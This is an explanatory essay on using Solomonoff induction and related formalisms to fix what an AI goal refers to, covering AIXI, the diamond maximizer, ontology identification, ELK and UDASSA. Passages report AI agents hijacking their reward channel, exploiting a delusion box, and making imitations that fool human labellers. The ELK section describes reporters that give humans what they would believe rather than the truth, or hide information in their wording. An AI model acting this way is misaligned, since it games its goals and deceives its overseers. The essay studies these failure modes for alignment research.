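# Solomonoff Induction and Reference to Real-World Objects in AI Alignment

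## What is Solomonoff induction, and why use it to say what a goal refers to?

Solomonoff induction is an idealised method of prediction that the mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed in the 1960s. It treats every computer program as a possible explanation of the data and gives shorter programs more weight. It then combines the predictions of the programs that fit the data, according to their weights. No computer can carry it out exactly, and learning theorists usually use it as a standard for judging practical methods. Some researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their builders intend, want to use it instead to settle what the terms in a goal refer to.

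Suppose someone builds a machine with the goal "do what this person would want". The builder knows who "this person" is, but the machine has only a string of symbols. Until something ties those symbols to one human being out of eight billion, the goal doesn't rank any action above any other. The goal needs a referent, which is the philosophical term for the thing in the world that a word or symbol picks out.

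### Examples, rewards and definitions

Training a machine on a thousand photographs labeled "Alice" doesn't ensure that it learns the concept of Alice, because the photographs fit other concepts just as well, such as "someone who looks like Alice" or "a picture of Alice". A capable machine can bring about situations in which these concepts no longer apply to the same things. For instance, it could print many pictures of Alice, which would satisfy a goal about pictures of Alice but not one about Alice herself.

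A builder can use a reward signal to avoid naming the goal. The builder sends the machine a high number when it behaves well, and the machine learns to get high numbers. But the machine may then pursue the number itself, and *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* warns that it may "wirehead", or take over its own reward function. The paper therefore considers a utility function (a rule that gives each outcome a value) over states of affairs in the world instead. This avoids the reward problem, but the builder now has to write a formula that mentions states of affairs, and so has to specify what its terms refer to.

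The appeal of a mathematical definition is that it gives every term in the goal an exact meaning. Whether the world would go well under a perfect pursuit of that goal then has an answer that doesn't depend on how a particular AI divides the world into concepts or later revises them. The best-known early attempt is Christiano's *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012). He didn't think it was an adequate solution, but to his knowledge it was the first precise specification of a goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without caveats. The proposal is to take a mathematical model of one human brain, place it in a hypothetical environment with unlimited computing power, let it reflect for as long as it needs, and define the AI's goal as whatever the model finally decides. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023), a blog post critical of the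 proposal, compares the result to the number of primes below 2^(2^100), which takes one line to define and is very hard to compute.

A precisely stated goal can still be a bad one. Taylor et al. (2016) observe that naive attempts to write down an objective such as "cure Parkinson's disease without doing anything drastic" usually yield functions that turn out to reward behaviour nobody intended. Another difficulty is that Alice's brain, unlike a prime number, is not a mathematical object. A mathematical definition can include a record of her, such as a file of brain scans, because a file is a string of bits. The definition then needs a rule for getting from those bits to the thing that produced them. Induction can provide this rule because it infers a source from its data. Solomonoff's version is attractive because it has an exact definition and covers every source that a computer could simulate.

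### Building the universal prior

Solomonoff induction starts with a reference machine, which is a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer with unlimited memory that can run any program that any other computer can run. Choosing a reference machine is in effect choosing a programming language. The machine reads bits one at a time from an input tape and writes bits one at a time to an output tape, and it can't change what it has written. Each program is a string of input bits and serves as a hypothesis about where the data come from.

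Given data in the form of a bit string x, Solomonoff induction considers the programs that make the machine print output beginning with x. If the input 0110 is enough to do this, so is every longer input that begins with 0110, such as 01100 or 01101. To avoid double counting, Solomonoff induction counts only 0110 and leaves out its extensions. The remaining set of programs is prefix-free, which means that no program in it is the beginning of another.

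Each program of length ℓ gets the weight 2^(−ℓ), so one extra bit halves the weight. The universal prior of x is the sum:

M(x) = the sum of 2^(−ℓ(p)) over all programs p in the collection for x.

Each program's weight is the probability that fair coin flips spell it out, which is 2⁻¹⁰ for a 10-bit program. *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence* defines M(x) as the probability that the machine's output starts with x when fair coin flips fill its input tape. Because the collection is prefix-free, no run of flips can spell out two of its programs, so their probabilities sum to at most 1. Without the prefix-free condition, the extensions of 0110 alone would add another 1/16 at every length, and the sum would be infinite.

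We then predict the next bit by ordinary conditioning, that is, by updating the probabilities on the data seen so far. Given data x, the probability that the next bit is 1 is M(x1)/M(x), where x1 means x followed by a 1. Programs that printed something other than x contribute to neither M(x1) nor M(x).

Suppose the data so far are ten zeros, and suppose (the lengths are invented) that a 10-bit program prints zeros forever while a 15-bit program prints ten zeros and then ones forever. Both programs fit the data, but they predict different eleventh bits. Their weights are 1/1,024 and 1/32,768, so the odds are 32 to 1 in favour of another zero. If these were the only two programs, the predictor would give zero a probability of 32/33, about 97%. If the next bit turned out to be a 1, the 10-bit program would be ruled out and the 15-bit program would have all the weight. Simplicity only decides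 between programs that still fit the data. The number of programs matters too, since thirty-two 15-bit programs that fit the ten zeros and predicted a 1 would together have had the same weight as the 10-bit program.

Some programs print ten zeros and then run forever without printing anything more. They count towards M(x) but towards neither continuation, so the probabilities that the next bit is 0 or 1 can add up to less than one. Theorists either rescale the probabilities to sum to one or treat the gap as the probability that the data end.

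Solomonoff induction can also be described as Bayesian updating on a mixture of all computable probability distributions, which is Yudkowsky's (2021) one-line summary in *A Semitechnical Introductory Dialogue on Solomonoff Induction*. Here a hypothesis can be a random process, such as a biased coin, and simpler processes get more weight. *Monotone Conditional Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* notes that the two definitions agree up to a constant factor.

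The measure of simplicity at work here is Kolmogorov complexity, written K: the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a given object. A million zeros have a very low complexity, because a short loop prints them. A record of a million coin flips almost certainly has a complexity of about a million, because no program does much better than to copy it out. K depends on the reference machine, since a pattern that one language expresses in a single instruction may take a page in another. The invariance theorem limits the damage. For any two reference machines U and V there is a constant c such that, for every string x,

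K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + c.

The proof uses an interpreter, which is code that lets U imitate V. A program for U can start with this interpreter and continue with V's shortest program for x. The constant c is the interpreter's length, which doesn't depend on x. Similarly, the priors of any two machines differ by at most a constant factor. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) lists the prior's dependence on the choice of machine as one of two well-known problems with the method. The other is that nobody can compute the prior.

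### What the method guarantees

The case for Solomonoff induction as a predictor rests on a theorem, and a version for sources without randomness can be proved in a few lines. Suppose a 15-bit program generates the data. It never makes a mistake, so it never drops out of the sum, and M(x) stays at 2⁻¹⁵ or above however long x becomes. The product of the probabilities that the predictor gave to each bit that actually came can't be smaller than M(x). When the predictor guesses wrong, it has given the true bit a probability of one half or less, so every wrong guess at least halves the product. Since the product can't fall below 2⁻¹⁵, the predictor can make at most fifteen mistakes. In the example above, the eleventh bit had a probability of 1/33, which would by itself have accounted for about five of the fifteen halvings.

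So the total number of mistakes over an infinite future is at most the length of the shortest program that generates the data. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives a slightly looser bound, about 1.4 times the length of a program that generates the data.

No predictor can guess every bit from a random source, so the fair comparison is with a predictor that knows the true distribution, μ. The lower bound on M becomes M(x) ≥ 2^(−K(μ)) μ(x), which implies a theorem of Solomonoff's. As *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* states it, the total mean squared distance between Solomonoff's probabilities and the informed predictor's is bounded by the Kolmogorov complexity of μ. (Exact versions include a small constant factor.) This sum over infinitely many steps can be finite only if its terms shrink towards zero, so the two predictors' probabilities converge.

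This is a strong result, since the source only has to be computable and the predictor needn't know anything else about it. But the strongest kind of convergence fails for a coin whose bias is an uncomputable number, an example given in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*. The speed of convergence also depends on the source's complexity. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) describes it as fast in practice "as long as the sequence is not too complex". If a source has a complexity of a million bits, the predictor could make something like a million mistakes. The theorem doesn't limit when they occur, so a predictor can do well for years and still make more of them later.

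For reference, though, the more important limit is that the theorem deals only with strings of bits, their probabilities, and the lengths of programs. It has no term for a person or a file. If the data come from a camera in Alice's office, the theorem guarantees good forecasts of the pixels. It doesn't guarantee that the program behind those forecasts has a part that corresponds to Alice, still less that anyone could find that part, because two programs with the same output predict equally well whatever goes on inside them. Using the prior to refer to Alice therefore requires an additional step.

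No machine can run Solomonoff induction, but Yudkowsky defends studying it by analogy with chess. Edgar Allan Poe argued in the nineteenth century that no automaton could play the game. In 1950 Claude Shannon described how to play it perfectly with unlimited computing power. No program beat the world champion until 1997, but Shannon was no longer confused about what the task was. A commenter on the dialogue objects that Shannon's search, though enormous, is finite, whereas Solomonoff induction needs infinite computation, so the step from ignorance to an ideal solution is smaller here than it was in chess. This objection seems right, and it weakens the method as a first draft of a practical algorithm. It does little harm to the method as a test, because if reference fails even with unlimited computing power, a faster computer won't fix the problem.

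The standard model of an agent that reasons this way is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter devised. At each step, AIXI takes an action, then receives an observation and a reward from an unknown environment. Its hypotheses are programs that take its actions as input and output observations and rewards, and it weights those that fit its history by 2 to the minus their length. It then calculates the expected total reward of every possible course of action up to some horizon, and takes the first step of the best one. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* describes AIXI as a Bayes-optimal reinforcement learner, meaning that it gets the most expected reward its prior allows, but adds that it can't be made to solve arbitrary tasks because it eventually hijacks its reward. *A utility maximizing varient of AIXI* says this happens because such an agent can only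 optimise the input it receives, not parts of the world it can't observe. So although AIXI predicts as well as the theory permits, its goal refers only to its own input channel.

### The prior as belief and the prior as definition

AIXI uses the universal prior to form its beliefs about what will happen, while its goal, the reward, comes from elsewhere. Christiano's proposal uses induction to define the goal itself. *Formalizing Value Extrapolation*, the online discussion in which he presented the idea, describes a definition that specifies a brute-force search for a model of a human that explains a set of brain-imaging data. The AI may never carry out this search, and may form its everyday beliefs by a different method, such as a neural network.

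These two uses are easy to confuse, and much of the argument over whether Solomonoff induction can specify what a goal refers to depends on distinguishing them.

An AI whose goal mentions the prior only has to reason about it, whereas an AI that uses the prior for its beliefs has to compute it or something close to it. One participant in the discussion describes a program X whose output determines the goal, and says the AI doesn't have to run X, "only to reason about the likely outputs of program X". Mathematicians regularly reason about quantities they can't calculate. *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* questions the usual assumption that an agent must be able to compute its own utility function. A discussion of *PreDCA*, Vanessa Kosoy's proposal for a formally specified alignment protocol, suggests that the AI makes better and better guesses about the uncomputable parts, much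 as a person can judge a mathematical statement likely to be true without having a proof.

How far this can go is disputed. In the best objection in the Christiano discussion, the definition contains only a cryptographic hash of the brain-imaging data, a short fingerprint from which nobody can feasibly recover the original. The definition tells the AI to find the data by brute force and then proceed as before. Mathematically, the definition is almost unchanged and still picks out the same human. Yet an AI that can't break the hash can't work out from the formula even that the human would disapprove of torture. The reply in the thread is that the AI can see that people have good models of one another, and can borrow those models or simply ask. The objector doubts that this works, since the AI would first need a usable model of a human, and its builders couldn't give it a formal account of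 what "torture" means. The objection does establish that a definition can specify exactly what it refers to and still be useless to the AI that has to act on it. The reply may be enough for the original proposal, where the data are available to study, but it requires the AI to connect what people tell it with a formula about a string of bits, and nobody in the exchange shows how it would do that.

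The two cases also differ in whether later observations can correct a mistake. If the prior leads an AI to a false belief about tomorrow's weather, the AI can correct it after observing the weather, and the theorem above limits how often such errors can happen. But suppose the formula, applied to the file of brain scans, picks out the scanner or a simulated copy of Alice. No later observation counts against that result, because the formula fixes the goal. An AI with perfect beliefs would only find out sooner that it serves the scanner or the copy. The error bound applies to a series of predictions, each followed by new data. It doesn't cover a single reading of a fixed file, which is how Christiano's definition uses induction.

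An AI's beliefs still matter after the prior is taken out of them. Christiano's AI still has to look at the world and judge which actions would raise the value of its formula. One participant in the discussion says the "sketchy part" is that the AI would draw mathematical conclusions from the assumption that its environment is itself drawn from a universal distribution. Another suggests letting the hypothetical human choose the right distribution, but the AI needs some way of forming beliefs before it can find out what that human would choose.

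## Does a program that predicts the data contain the objects we mean?

People are hard to define, so much of the work on reference uses a simpler target. In *Diamond maximizer*, Yudkowsky (2015) asks for the design of an agent that would create as much diamond as physically possible, given vast computing power. The amount of diamond is the number of carbon atoms bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms, added up over time, and any nucleus with six protons counts as carbon. This goal involves no difficult ethics and has no obvious loophole. If nobody can specify even this agent, the complexity of human values can't be the whole problem. In a comment on the page, Christiano doubts that diamonds are a much easier target than what people really care about.

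Yudkowsky also describes a simplified version, in which the agent's computer is separate from the world it observes and the agent doesn't have to deal with similar agents. He thinks the main remaining difficulty is finding the diamonds in the agent's model of the world. Researchers call this ontology identification. An ontology is the set of kinds of things that a model contains.

### Why AIXI can't maximise diamond

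Suppose we try to make AIXI maximise diamonds instead of reward. Arbital's article *Ontology identification problem* points out that we understand the output of each program in AIXI's prior because we know what it has to match, such as the data from a webcam. We don't know what the rest of the program represents. Even if its memory held a model of every atom in the world, we wouldn't know which parts represented carbon. In an extreme case, the program might predict the webcam data by simulating a universe in which a civilisation evolves and predicts that data. A formula for counting our diamonds would then have to decode the simulated universe, find the civilisation, and work out what its members believe about diamonds in our universe.

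Asking instead for pictures of diamonds fails for the same reason as asking for pictures of Alice, because the agent could put a picture in front of the webcam. Soares (2015), in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, argues that no general patch exists while the goal is about what the agent observes, because an agent's score has to depend on what happened in the world. But in AIXI's framework, what happened is recorded as a program and a history of actions and observations, and Soares asks how anyone could measure diamond, money, or human flourishing from those alone.

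This obstacle remains in more recent work on AIXI. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) extends AIXI from rewards to a much wider class of utility functions, partly because alignment may require goals that a user can specify. But these functions still assign values to histories of actions and percepts, so although a builder can express far more goals, they are all about what passes through the agent's input and output channels.

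### Programs that predict alike and differ inside

Some programs make the same predictions as one another whatever the agent does, so no amount of data can determine which of them matches the real world.

Suppose the agent can press a button that launches an automated diamond factory into deep space, from which no signal ever returns. One program keeps simulating the factory and its growing pile of diamonds. A second program deletes the factory once it is out of range. Both output the same observations for every sequence of actions. If the second program needs three more bits for its extra rule, the odds are 8 to 1 in favour of the first. No observation changes these odds, because each one multiplies both weights by the same factor. The error bound for Solomonoff induction holds whichever program is right, so a predictor doesn't need to know which one is, but a diamond maximiser has to decide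 whether to press the button. Its decision depends on a three-bit difference in program length, which could differ on another reference machine.

Two programs can also simulate the same world but store it differently. One might keep a list of atoms with their positions. Another might store the density of matter as a sum of waves, much as some image formats store frequencies rather than pixels. No single place in memory would then correspond to one atom. A rule that counts atoms by counting list entries would work for the first program but give a meaningless result for the second.

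So the expected amount of diamond that follows from an action is a sum over programs of

(the program's weight) × (the amount of diamond in that program's world if the agent takes the action).

The universal prior supplies the weights, but neither it nor the predictions determine the amounts. We also can't accept every decoding rule that finds diamonds in a program, because a sufficiently elaborate rule could "find" any number of them in almost anything.

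### Fixing the representation in advance

One fix is to allow only hypotheses whose format we understand. Arbital's example is AIXI-atomic, an agent that considers only universes built from classical atoms, as physicists might have modelled them in 1900. Every hypothesis represents carbon atoms in the same way, so a fixed piece of code can count the ones bonded to four other carbon atoms.

This works until the agent sees evidence of nuclear and quantum physics. No universe in its hypothesis space directly represents ours, so the simplest hypothesis that fits is probably a universe of classical atoms containing an enormous computer, which simulates quantum physics and sends the results to the webcam. The agent then tries to make diamonds in the imaginary universe around that computer. Adding quantum universes to the hypothesis space doesn't help if the counting code finds no carbon in them.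 Even if those universes have 99.9999% of the weight, they score zero whatever the agent does, so its actions depend only on the remaining 0.0001%.

We'd like the agent to conclude that carbon atoms are nuclei with six protons and carry on. Arbital calls this utility rebinding. We could hard-code modern physics instead, but physicists have known about quantum fields for less than a century, and there may be something beneath them. A practical system would probably meet the problem much sooner. *Ontology identification*, a tutorial that accompanies the article, describes programmers who locate the "carbon" part of an AI's model by showing it graphite and diamonds, then lose track of that part when the AI reorganises its model to compute more efficiently, even though the physics hasn't changed.

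A less rigid restriction is to require every hypothesis to be a causal model, a network of variables in which arrows run from causes to effects. Such models can still account for any computable data, because one can embed any program in a causal model. They also give meaning to a phrase like "the cause of these pictures of diamonds", but the phrase is ambiguous because the causes of a picture include the light that reached the camera, the diamond, the geological pressure that formed it and the laws of physics. Several sets of labelled pictures might together narrow this down, but the tutorial leaves open which sets would be enough. Arbital also notes the risk that the most natural causal model of our world may simulate some other kind of program, with the diamonds hidden inside that program as before.

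People seem to cope with changes in physical theory because they think at several levels. An engineer thinks about wings when designing an aeroplane and about atoms when doing chemistry. An agent with a separate high-level concept of diamond might keep that concept and revise only its account of what diamonds are made of. Both pages say nobody has a formal theory of such multi-level models, even for an agent with infinite computing power.

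### Translating the goal into a new model

Arbital also says that no candidate formula for rebinding exists, but de Blanc (2011) had already proposed a limited one in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. He considers an agent that has adopted a new model of the world but whose utility function is still defined over the states of its old one. His method looks for a map φ from each state of the new model to a probability distribution over states of the old model. The new state's utility is then the average utility of the old states, weighted by those probabilities.

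To choose φ, de Blanc also looks for a map back from old states to new ones, here called ψ. The two maps should let either model stand in for the other. Starting from a state in the new model, we should be able to translate it into the old model, predict the effect of an action there, translate the result back, and arrive close to the new model's own prediction. If T₀ and T₁ are the old and new models' predictions for an action, and A₀ and A₁ give the sensor readings they predict in each state, the method minimises

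D(T₁ ‖ ψT₀φ) + D(T₀ ‖ φT₁ψ), summed over actions, plus D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁ψ).

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how badly one set of probabilities approximates another. It is zero for a perfect match and infinite if the approximation gives probability zero to something that can happen. The products read from right to left, so ψT₀φ means "apply φ, then T₀, then ψ".

In a simple invented example of the method, the old model has two states, "no diamond" and "diamond". A tester beeps if there is a diamond. The action "make" always leads to "diamond", the action "crush" always leads to "no diamond", and the goal gives "diamond" a utility of 1. The agent then learns that there are two kinds of diamond, carbon-12 and the slightly heavier carbon-13. "Make" produces each kind half the time, and the tester beeps for both.

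| State in the new model | Tester | φ sends it to | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| No diamond | silent | No diamond | 0 |
| Carbon-12 diamond | beeps | Diamond | 1 |
| Carbon-13 diamond | beeps | Diamond | 1 |

In the other direction, ψ sends "diamond" to each of the two kinds with probability one half. We check "make" by translating any state of the new model into the old model, applying the action to get "diamond", and translating back. The result is half carbon-12 and half carbon-13, exactly as the new model predicts. The other checks also match exactly, so the total is zero, and no other pair of maps gives zero. If φ sent carbon-13 diamonds to "no diamond", the old model would predict silence where the tester beeps, and the total would be infinite.

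The agent keeps making both kinds of diamond, which seems right. But if the third state is relabelled "imitation that sets off the tester", every number stays the same, so φ does too, and the agent values imitations as highly as diamonds. De Blanc requires the translation to depend only on the structure of the models, not the names of their states, so his method can't treat the two cases differently. In the method's defence, the old model didn't distinguish diamonds from imitations either, so the goal never specified which one the builder meant. A more detailed old model would help with imitations that it represented differently from diamonds.

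Sometimes a better model can't settle whether something counts as the object we mean, because there is no hidden fact to find. The tutorial gives the example of whether diamonds made of carbon-14 should count, and compares this to whether a chimpanzee is a person. Once we learn that minds have parts, we have to decide how much we value a creature with only some of them. A translation rule will settle such questions even if nobody intended it to.

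De Blanc tested the method on an agent in a corridor. The agent initially believes that the corridor has four squares, wants to stand at the right-hand end, and then discovers that there are five squares. He ran a search ten times from random starting points and found several local optima. The best one matched the right-hand end of the new corridor to that of the old one, and split the new middle square about equally between the two old inner squares. The agent's goal was still to stand at the right-hand end. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it is computationally infeasible for large models. It also requires both models to be finite lists of states, while a hypothesis in the universal prior is a program with unlimited memory.

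### Valuing the state of a learned model

In *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), Hibbard tried to stop agents from deceiving themselves. Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau had described a "delusion box", a device that lets an agent rewrite its own observations, and argued that a reward-seeking agent would use it. Hibbard noticed that his own goals depend on his model of the world rather than directly on his observations. He wants his dogs to be happy, and when they are out of sight, he judges how they are from that model, in which they are resting in the kitchen.

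His agent therefore first finds the single program q that best explains its history, which is the one that maximises (probability of the history given q) × (prior probability of q). It then computes utility from q's internal states, averaging over those it can't determine. If q has a variable for "there is a diamond in the vault" that is true with probability 0.9, an outcome worth 1 if the diamond is there scores 0.9. Holding a photograph in front of the camera doesn't raise the score if q represents the photograph as a photograph. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, a later note, accepts that everything depends on an accurate model, but says that an agent without one has simpler problems, just as someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself while drying his hair.

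This separates the goal from the input channel, which AIXI's reward can't do. But the builder has to write the utility function before the agent has learned q. Hibbard proposes writing specifications that the agent later matches to structures in its model. A specification for a person might include a name, an address, a physical description and some photographs. He acknowledges that the specifications may match nothing, in which case the agent fails or keeps looking, and that the approach can't work if the builder knows nothing about the environment. He demonstrates the approach with two small examples and doesn't claim a general proof.

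The matching step is still ontology identification, but it is more tractable because the agent compares a description with one learned model instead of interpreting every possible program. Relying on a single program is risky, though. In the factory example, Hibbard's rule would discard the deleting program entirely because it is three bits longer. If the deleting program were the shorter one, the agent would treat the distant diamonds as nonexistent. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), Hibbard's later book, adds that utility has to depend on the agent's entire history because the model does. New evidence can therefore change the value of things that happened long ago.

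### Defining a concept by labelled examples

If descriptions are hard to match, a builder could give examples instead. Soares (2015), in *The Value Learning Problem*, suggests that a system might infer what a set of labels refers to using the same methods it uses to infer the causes of its sense data. When the system finds a better model of the world, it could reinterpret the same labels in terms of that model. He considers this promising but far from a formal proposal.

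The universal prior looks like a good way to formalize the concept "diamond". We collect thousands of recorded scenes, have an expert label each one "diamond" or "not diamond", and count a new scene as containing a diamond if Solomonoff induction predicts the label "diamond" for it. We don't need to search inside any program for carbon, because the label is part of the output.

The labels come from the expert, who can make mistakes. Suppose a certain kind of imitation fools her, and that she mislabels one scene in a hundred. The random-error hypothesis predicts the truth and treats her mistakes as random errors with a probability of 1%. The labeller hypothesis predicts her judgement, mistakes included. The random-error hypothesis loses about 0.08 bits per label on average, because it can't predict which labels will be wrong. If the labeller hypothesis takes 1,000 more bits to write down,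 it catches up after about 12,400 labels, and beyond that its advantage grows without limit. The convergence theorem therefore favours the hypothesis the builder doesn't want, because the true source of the data is a person writing labels. An agent that maximises the predicted label does well by making things that fool her.

If the builder removes every mistake from the examples, both hypotheses fit perfectly, and program length decides between them. Simulating a human expert may not take a much longer program than defining diamond, because a program that models the recorded scenes in enough detail may already include the expert, and then it needs only a short instruction to read off her answer. Which program is shorter depends on details that nobody can check. Soares would like the system to notice such ambiguities and ask its operators about them, but he worries that it might spend weeks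 asking about wind patterns and elevation before asking anything important. The answers would also come from the same fallible people.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) posed the same problem for neural networks in 2021. ARC's *Eliciting latent knowledge* (ELK) describes a model that predicts what cameras will show after a sequence of actions. Some actions tamper with the cameras so that the video looks fine whatever is really happening. The predictor may contain information that someone has tampered with a camera, even though the predicted video doesn't show it. ARC wants to train a second model, called a "reporter", to read the predictor's internal state and answer questions about what is really happening.

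If people label the training answers, two different reporters can get a perfect score. A direct translator converts the predictor's internal state into human terms and answers truthfully. A human simulator works out what a person watching the video would believe and gives that answer. Their answers match on every example that people can label correctly, but differ when the tampering fools people. ARC describes the core difficulty as learning to map between the AI's model of the world and a human's, and relates it closely to ontology identification.

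ARC offered prizes for solutions, but the human simulator proved hard to rule out. *ELK prize results* describes a proposal to reward reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's internal state, since a human simulator could ignore most of that state. The counterexample is a reporter that uses the internal state as a source of random numbers. It works out which worlds a person would consider possible after watching the video, picks one at random, and answers as if that world were real. Its answers vary enough to earn the reward, and it may still be simpler and faster than an honest translator.

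Another entry, *elk contest submission route understanding through the human*, makes the predictor depend on the reporter's answers for its forecasts. A human simulator would throw away information that the predictor needs, so honest reporting should lead to better forecasts. This favors honest reporting, but it restricts the predictor to what human concepts can express, which could make its forecasts much worse. The reporter might also pass extra information to the predictor through arbitrary details of its wording, while the plain meaning of its answers stayed false.

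Preferring the simplest reporter, as the universal prior would, may make things worse. A commenter on *implications of automated ontology identification* observes that a direct translator may have to be very long if the predictor is large and sophisticated. The length of a human simulator depends mainly on how complicated people are. So the better the predictor gets, the more a preference for simplicity may favour the simulator. Experiments on what trained networks represent can show how often this happens in practice, but ARC is looking for a method that works even in the worst case.

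### When the concept has no counterpart

All these repairs assume that the thing we value exists somewhere in an accurate model. This assumption is reasonable for diamonds. Soares thinks it plausible that any detailed model of a world with diamonds has some part that roughly corresponds to atoms, though the match may have many edge cases.

John Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* argues that human values are harder because they are about variables in people's own models of the world. In his example, an AI tries to learn what he wants by showing him snapshots of possible worlds and asking him to rank them. In one world, a genocide is taking place in a country he rarely thinks about. He would much prefer a world without it, but the snapshots don't show it, so he ranks the two worlds about equally. His preference is about the genocide itself, which he doesn't observe directly and would have to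 infer from evidence. Statisticians call such a quantity a latent variable.

A person's latent variables may not correspond to anything in the AI's model, or in the world. Someone may want above all to honour the wishes of an ancestor's spirit. If an AI with an accurate model of physics finds no spirits, it could try to preserve the family's memories, follow the instructions the ancestor left while alive, or drop the goal. De Blanc's method would choose whichever states best reproduced the old model's predictions, but the person might not care about predictions. A person may also never have worked out what they believe about things that do exist, and the available evidence may not settle it. Wentworth's later work on natural latents, which are variables that different accurate models should share, might cover diamonds and perhaps people, but it wouldn't supply a referent for the spirit.

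A commenter on Arbital's page thinks the diamond example has misled people about what makes the problem hard. Diamond is so precisely defined that people are tempted to write down a model of the world and point to the diamonds in it, which nobody would try with human values. The commenter says the serious proposals start from perceptions. Whatever process first taught the AI what "programmer" means could teach it again after its model of physics changes, and its beliefs about what the word refers to would probably adjust on their own. The commenter also says that Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, independently had the same response.

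This seems right as a criticism of AIXI-atomic, and it makes changes in physics look less alarming. It's less convincing as an answer to the labeller problem, which arises precisely for methods that learn from perceptions, and the commenter grants that it's hard to get agents to care about things in the real world. It does suggest trying to locate fewer things, though. Christiano's definition only has to locate a human, because the human inside it can decide what to do about diamonds, spirits and distant genocides. Arbital warns that locating the human could fail in the same way, if an AI has been told that its programmers consist of carbon atoms and can find only quantum fields.

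## How could recorded data pick out one person in the world?

In Christiano's definition of a goal, only a file of data about a person's brain connects the formula to that person. If the file contains scans of Alice's brain, her brain caused the patterns in the data, so the simplest explanation of the data should include her.

### Laws, starting conditions and a locator

One kind of program that could produce the file contains the laws of physics and a description of how the universe began. It simulates the universe, then reads and prints the bits stored at one place and moment. The part that specifies the place, the moment, and how to read the bits is the locator. Without it, the program could simulate the universe but couldn't select which bits to print.

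Picking one item out of N takes about log₂ N bits. The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms, so picking one atom takes about 266 bits. The universe is about 13.8 billion years old, or 4.4 × 10²⁶ nanoseconds, so picking one nanosecond takes about 89 more. The total is about 355 bits, the same as 44 characters of ordinary text. This total grows slowly with the size of the universe, since a million times as many atoms would add only 20 bits.

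These figures are only an illustration. They depend on the atoms coming in a numbered list, and they leave out the rule for turning the state of a piece of hardware into zeros and ones. If this rule, the laws and the starting conditions take another 9,645 bits, the whole program is 10,000 bits long.

This program competes with every other program that prints the same file. The crudest competitor contains a copy of the file and an instruction to print it. Another uses statistical regularities, such as the fact that neighbouring points in a brain scan tend to be about equally bright, without representing a brain or a scanner. Suppose the file has a million bits, 2,000 bits of statistical rules make 30% of a scan predictable, and the simulated world makes 40% of it predictable. The rest is noise, which each program has to store bit by bit. The table uses invented lengths to compare these programs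 on the brain scans and on a file of a million coin flips.

| Program | Length for coin flips | Length for brain scans |
|---|---|---|
| Prints a stored copy | 1,000,100 | 1,000,100 |
| Uses statistical rules | 1,002,000 | 702,000 |
| Simulates the world and reads off the file | 1,010,000 | 610,000 |

For the coin flips, simulating the world adds about 10,000 bits to the program without helping to predict the results. Even if the laws and starting conditions of the real world settled how each coin landed, the starting conditions would have to contain the information about the flips, which would lengthen the program by that amount. There is no way around this, because very few files have a program much shorter than themselves, whether or not the program simulates a world. There are 2ⁿ files of n bits but fewer than 2^(n−k) programs shorter than n−k bits, so fewer than one file in 2^k has a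 program more than k bits shorter than itself. For a saving of more than 20 bits, that is fewer than one file in a million.

For the brain scans, the program that simulates the world is about 390,000 bits shorter than the one that stores a copy of the data, and each bit doubles the odds in its favor. This advantage comes entirely from structure in the scans that the simulated physics explains and the other programs miss. The world program is the shortest only if the file is long enough. With only 50,000 bits of scans, it would take 40,000 bits and the statistical program 37,000, so the best explanation would contain no Alice and no scanner. In this example, the world program overtakes the statistical one at 80,000 bits of scans, or ten kilobytes.

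Once the leading programs all simulate the same world, the data also determine which part of it the file came from. A locator for Bob's scans is about as long as one for Alice's, but a program that uses Bob's locator outputs Bob's scans and would need a long list of corrections to turn them into Alice's. Distinguishing one person among eight billion takes only 33 bits, and a good scan contains far more than 33 bits about whose brain it shows.

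So a long, structured record can pick out one place in the universe using a few hundred bits. Strictly speaking, that place is a spot in the scanner's memory, and Alice is only one of the causes of what is stored there, just as a diamond is only one of the causes of its picture. The locator specifies where to read the file, but not which of the file's causes the builder meant.

### Weighing observers by their locators

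The same arithmetic appears in a theory about what observers should believe about who they are. It is called UDASSA, for "universal distribution plus absolute self-selection assumption". Wei Dai proposed it on a mailing list in the late 1990s and has since rejected it. UDASSA applies the universal prior to the question "which observer am I?", and gives each candidate a weight of

2^(−(bits for the world + bits for the locator)),

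added up over all the programs that pick out that observer's experience. Suppose two exact copies of Alice exist in the same world, and that one has a 300-bit locator and the other a 310-bit locator. A copy who wonders which one she is should, according to UDASSA, give odds of 1,024 to 1 that she is the first.

This is strange, because most people would say the odds are even. The theory is attractive mainly because it still gives an answer if the universe contains infinitely many observers. Nobody can spread probability evenly over an infinite list, since equal shares would add up to either zero or infinity. Weights based on program length avoid this problem because they add up to at most one.

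We can trust UDASSA's verdicts only to the extent that we know which locators are short, and we know almost nothing about that. Even the division of a program into a world part and a locator part is an assumption. A program could save space by using the same bits twice, first as the laws of physics and then as a set of coordinates. Picking out the place with those coordinates would then take very few extra bits, though nothing about it is physically special.

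A definition that starts from a file has a smaller version of this problem. The file rules out most of the universe, because most places don't contain it. But if several places do, the data matches them all equally well, and which one the definition picks out depends on the lengths of their locators.

Kosoy and Appel's *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* makes this look more serious. They think the locator, which they call a bridge rule, probably takes more bits to describe than the laws of physics. It has to translate the basic quantities of a physical theory, such as a quantum wavefunction, into something like the pixel values of a camera, and a wavefunction contains no numbered list of atoms. If they are right, the translation takes many more bits than the 355 needed to specify an atom and a nanosecond. They grant that the whole rule is still short compared with a description of the complete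 state of the universe.

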